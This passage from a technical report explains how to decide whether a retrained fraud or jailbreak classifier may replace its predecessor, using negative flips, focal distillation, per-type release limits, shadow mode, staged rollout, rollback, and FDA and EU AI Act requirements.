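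Versions of a classifier must be compared at the same number of alarms. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of one kind of jailbreak from 11% to 100%. A retrained version with a slightly looser threshold could show the same increase without having learned anything.

The team should report each type separately, even at a matched false-alarm rate. One detector had an AUC of 0.918 on a family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% false-alarm limit. It compares prompts with stored examples, so the researchers replaced 200 of those examples with ones resembling that family and reset the threshold. Detection of the family rose to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. With a different language model, the same repair lowered detection of the target family from 44% to 32% and of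 the others from 47% to 10%.

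## Deciding whether the retrained model may replace the old one

A retrained classifier nearly always makes some mistakes that the old one didn't. Researchers call a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is a mistake that the new model corrects.

Suppose the hypothetical team is considering the new version from the beginning of this report, which catches more events in total but none of type B. Suppose also that it catches all nine type A events that the old version misses each day, but newly misses three others:

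| | Caught by the old version | Negative flips | Positive flips | Caught by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 171 | 3 | 9 | 177 |
| Type B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 175 | 7 | 9 | 177 |

Each version flags 1,000 cases a day, and 800 of those are the same, so the new version flags 200 cases that the old one does not. Of these, 191 are false alarms, which bring the total number of negative flips to 198.

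The 198 flips can look like few or many, depending on the denominator. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide negative flips by all test cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right. The hypothetical rate is 0.02% either way, because nearly every case is harmless and both versions handle it correctly. The rate rises to 4% among events the old version caught, and to 100% among the type B events it caught. Of these rates, only the 100% would be a reason to stop the release.

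### How many flips to expect

Some flips are unavoidable. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. More training data doesn't prevent flips either. In another of their tests, doubling the training images cut the error rate from 28.6% to 23.7%, yet the predictions for 4% of the test images went from right to wrong.

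Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that detectors missed up to 3–6% of previously caught malware after an update, even with methods designed to limit forgetting. Forgetting is usually measured as a fall in average accuracy, which equals the rate of negative flips (correct predictions that become wrong) minus the rate of positive flips (wrong predictions that become correct). By this measure, an update that breaks three cases in ten and repairs three others shows no forgetting. Old malware still matters because a few Android families dominate for years, and attackers reuse their programs with small changes.

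Predicting which cases will flip would help, but it seems hard. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to be ones the model was uncertain about, though uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from the rest. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even confident, correct answers can flip. *No Universal Signal* tested signals from language models and found none that works for every update. So the team has to run both versions on its stored events and compare them case by case.

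### People who relied on the old version

A negative flip can do more harm than a mistake the old version also made, because people may have learned to trust the system on that kind of case. Suppose the nine type A events that the old detector misses are all gift-card purchases. The bank's staff know this, so they check gift-card purchases by hand and catch seven of the nine. Together, the staff and the detector stop 178 type A frauds a day.

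The new version catches all nine gift-card frauds, most of which people were already catching, but misses three at petrol stations, where nobody checks because the detector had never failed there. As a result, the detector catches 177 type A frauds instead of 171, but the bank stops 177 in total instead of 178.

Staff may not adjust quickly to the retrained model. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. A more useful notice would name the kinds of cases the new version handles worse, so that staff know where to resume checking.

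### Training the new version to keep old successes

The main way to reduce flips is distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which puts more weight on cases the old model got right. It adds a penalty of (α + β)d for each of those cases and αd for each other case, where d is half the squared distance between the two models' raw scores. The best results came from α = 1 and β = 5.

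They tested this by training the same kind of network twice on the same images. The first network's error rate was 30.2%, or 26.1% for the version that averaged 16 networks:

| Training of the second model | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on images the first model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
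| Average of 16 networks, for both old and new models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging worked best because networks with different starting values make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But it takes 16 times as much computing to train and run. Focal distillation avoids the extra computing but loses a little accuracy. When the second model was a larger network, focal distillation raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%, which removed part of the update's benefit.

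Ghiani and colleagues added focal distillation to several ways of updating malware detectors, which cut negative flips by up to half, usually with little loss of detection. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead blends the old and new models' parameters. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model that answers questions about images decline to answer. It sets the threshold based on how many correct answers the model would lose on held-out images.

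These methods treat every correct answer alike, which is a problem for rare types. The hypothetical detector classifies 999,150 cases a day correctly, but only four are type B events, so the penalty would mostly preserve its decisions on harmless cases. The base weight α would also pull the new version toward the old one's wrong scores on the 16 missed type B events. The team could set α to zero for misses that people have confirmed and raise β for type B. This adjustment follows from the formula, but these studies didn't test it.

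### A limit for each type

A simple release rule is to reject the retrained model if, for any one type of event, it misses too many of the cases the old model caught. Sangfor's guardrail system uses a similar rule, which doesn't allow the F1 score for any earlier threat to fall by more than five points.

The limit on lost events shouldn't be zero. Suppose the team tests a new version on 59 type B events that the old version caught. A version that would miss only 2% of such events in the long run has a 70% chance of missing at least one of the 59. With a limit of three, that version passes 97% of the time, while a version that would miss 20% passes only about 0.1% of the time.

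With many event types, even sensible limits will block good updates. If each of 20 types has an independent 5% chance of failing by accident, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. When a type fails, the team should therefore test more events of that type, or protect the type in some other way, before rejecting the whole update.

The team also needs to decide which changes require a test. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a breast-screening system in routine use. Changes to the model's architecture led to a full new test of diagnostic accuracy, but according to the paper, corrections to the code did not require one. Skipping the full test saves a lot of expert time. However, a coding change can accidentally alter the detector's inputs, and running a few hundred stored events through the detector takes minutes,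 so the hypothetical team should do at least that after every change.

### Running the new version silently

Before release, the team can run the retrained model on live cases without acting on its alerts, a practice often called shadow mode. This shows how the model behaves on current traffic, which tests on stored events can't do.

If analysts check only the old version's alerts, they confirm 175 events a day, and the new version flags 168 of them. The team sees the seven events the new version misses but not the nine that only it catches, so this one-sided feedback makes the new version look worse than it is. For a fair comparison, analysts also have to check the 200 cases a day that only the new version flags.

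Those checks add 20% to the workload, but they find the nine extra events, so the bank catches 184 events a day during the trial, more than with either version alone. If the team can handle the extra checks, waiting takes staff time but doesn't cause the bank to miss events.

The team can detect a total loss of type B in about two days, during which analysts confirm about eight type B events from the old version's alerts. If the new version still caught half of such events, it would have a 0.4% chance of missing all eight. Ruling out a loss of more than 5% takes about 15 days and 3,000 extra checks. Even then, there is a 61% chance that no type C event has occurred, so the team has to rely on stored and staged events for type C.

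A long delay is risky when cases change quickly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared a Windows malware detector trained on three months of data with one retrained every month. In the last two months of a 14-month dataset, the detector that wasn't retrained caught 96.2% of malware, while the monthly retrained one caught 99.5%. The detector that wasn't retrained also caught only 70% to 96% of malware from families absent from its training data, compared with 97% to 99% from known families. Two weeks of silent running would usually reduce detection far less than a year without updates, but the team shouldn't extend a trial indefinitely in the hope of seeing a type C event.

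### Keeping the old model or a fixed rule for one type

If the new version is better except on type B, the team can release it and keep the old version running for type B. The simplest arrangement is to flag a case if either version flags it. This still catches everything the old version would have caught, but analysts have to check 1,200 cases a day indefinitely.

A narrower arrangement displaces fewer of the new version's alerts. Suppose 40 of the old version's daily alerts resemble known type B events, including the four real ones. The team can reserve 40 of its 1,000 checks for them and drop the new version's 40 lowest-ranked alerts. If one in 50 of the dropped alerts is a real event, the team loses about one event a day and keeps the four type B events, without any extra checks.

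However, a model gets worse with age. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the detector that was never retrained had a threshold meant to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. The actual rate reached 0.62% in one month, although AUC stayed above 0.998. If the old version's alerts grew in the same proportion, the 40 reserved checks would become about 250. The team should cap these checks and replace the old version once a newer one can recognise type B.

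A fixed rule is more predictable than an old model but usually more brittle. For example, antivirus products combine machine learning with signatures, which are exact patterns from known malware. Ghiani and colleagues note that signatures keep detecting malware seen before but miss versions that an attacker has changed slightly.

For type C, a rule may be the only practical protection. If a rule based on past type C events matches 100 cases a day, analysts will make about 3,000 checks for each event that occurs. At $5 a check, a rule that catches every event would cost about $15,000 per event, which is justified only if type C events are very costly.

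The team also has to test its fallback. The newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, recommends writing down what the system will do instead, whom it will notify and how accurate the fallback should be. It warns that an untested fallback is only an assumption.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of traffic first, for example one card in ten. This works well against immediately obvious failures. If a faulty version flags six times as many cases as intended, the first stage produces 1,500 alerts a day in total, compared with 6,000 after a full release.

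A partial release helps less with a rare type. After a full release, two days without a confirmed type B event are enough to signal a problem. With a tenth of the traffic, collecting the same evidence takes 20 days. In both cases, the bank has by then missed about eight type B events that the old model would have caught.

The smaller stage has an advantage if confirmation is slow. If analysts take ten days to confirm a fraud, a full release loses another 40 type B catches while the team waits, and the small stage loses only four. The old version also continues to handle the other cards. If it still catches type B events there, the team knows that type B fraud hasn't stopped. However, most customers wait longer for any improvement.

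If a release goes wrong, the team can roll back to the old version, provided it has kept the old model, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. The team should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, because the overall figures may still favor the new version. Here, a rollback would recover seven events a day but lose nine others. It would be better to use the old version for type B and the new one for everything else, if the team has prepared for that.

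Rolling back the model doesn't undo its effects on the data. After ten days, the new version has missed 70 events that the old version would have flagged, 40 of them type B. Any that nobody has reported will enter the training set labeled as harmless. The team can run the old version on the stored traffic and check the 2,000 cases that only it would have flagged. This finds the 70 events late, but in time to correct their labels before the next round of training. People can also feed bad data into a retraining loop on purpose, which is another reason to have a person confirm labels and approve each release.

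### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-based medical devices before they go on sale. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future updates approved in advance by submitting a plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes that the plan doesn't cover can still require a new application.

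According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance calls for representative test data kept separate from training, and for acceptance criteria set in advance. The update shouldn't worsen any performance specification it isn't meant to change. The plan should also cover monitoring and the conditions for a rollback. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, adds that the plan should state when a change will happen and how much of the installed base will receive it, which allows a staged release.

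In one FDA example, described by the engineering company StarFish Medical, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care monitor to reduce false alarms while keeping recall within a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable drop. Suppose the hypothetical detector had a margin of three percentage points on overall recall, so recall could fall from 87.5% to 84.5%. A version that caught the same type A events but no type B events would pass with a recall of 85.5%.

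The rule against declines elsewhere would prevent this if the manufacturer had listed recall on type B as a separate specification. The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of rare events or require separate recall for every event type. Representative data alone isn't enough, because a test set with the natural share of type B events would need about three million cases to include 59 of them. The manufacturer has to propose a suitable test, and the FDA has to notice if it doesn't. The guidance also isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

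### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, deals with retraining loops more directly. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gives the example of a tool that screens applicants and learns outcomes only for those it let through, which is one-sided feedback.

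These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. Financial fraud detection isn't on the list, so the bank's version of the hypothetical detector would probably be exempt, while a hospital's version could be covered.

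A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. It's also unclear whether a classifier that engineers retrain and approve by hand "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify broader legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

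Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the developer must declare that level and the measures used in the instructions. But the article doesn't mention rare events or recall for each type. A developer could declare an overall recall of 87.5%, release a new version with 88.5%, and meet the declared figure even though the new version no longer detects any type B events. The duty to address feedback loops might require more, particularly if the loss came from training on the detector's own unflagged cases. But the article doesn't specify what evidence would show that a developer had done enough, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
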